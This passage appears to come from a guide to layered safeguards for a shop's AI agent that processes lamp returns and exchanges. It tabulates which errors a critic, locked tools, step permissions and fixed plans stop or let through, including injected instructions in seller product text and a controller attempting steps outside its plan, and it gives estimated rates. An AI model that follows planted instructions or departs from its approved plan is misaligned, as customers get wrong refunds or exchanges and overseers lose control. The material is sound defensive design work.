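Suppose the shop adopts all of these designs and moves the critic's check to just before step 5, where a rejection can still prevent the action.

| Error | What limits it | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Label says "return" | The customer's words, the confirmation message | A refund, if both the customer and the critic miss it |
| Exchange without consent | A tool locked until a "yes" is on record | A vague reply recorded as a "yes" |
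| Unplanned change of address | Step permissions | Nothing, unless the plan lists the change |
| Exchange for the wrong lamp | A rule that compares product and colour | A difference the rule omits, such as the size |
| False rejection before the exchange | A retry limit, then a person | A delay and the cost of a review |
| Exchange repeated after a timeout | A key, the store's limit of one exchange | A false report that the exchange failed |
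| Seller's product text contains instructions | A plan fixed in advance | A wrong fact about the lamp |

The rates from the earlier calculation give rough estimates of these effects. With a critic that reads the customer's words and permissions that stop every departure from the plan, wrong refunds go through in 3.3% of runs. Customers who read the confirmation properly would reduce that figure further. If the critic ran only at the end, the shop would issue wrong refunds in 8.5% of runs and merely withhold the message about most of them. However, the critic that reads the customer's words also holds back a correct exchange in 13.0% of all runs, and these make up 71% of everything it stops. Somebody has to review them, or the critic has to get better evidence. The harness stops another 15% of runs because the controller attempted a step outside the plan, including the 1.5% in which it was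 about to make the right exchange under the wrong label.

The request "My lamp is broken, please sort it out" remains a problem because it could mean a return or an exchange. The customer's words are passed along with the label, but a refund would still pass the permissions, the rules and probably the critic, even if the customer wanted an exchange. Only the customer can say which one they meant, and the confirmation in step 4 is their last chance to do so before the order changes.
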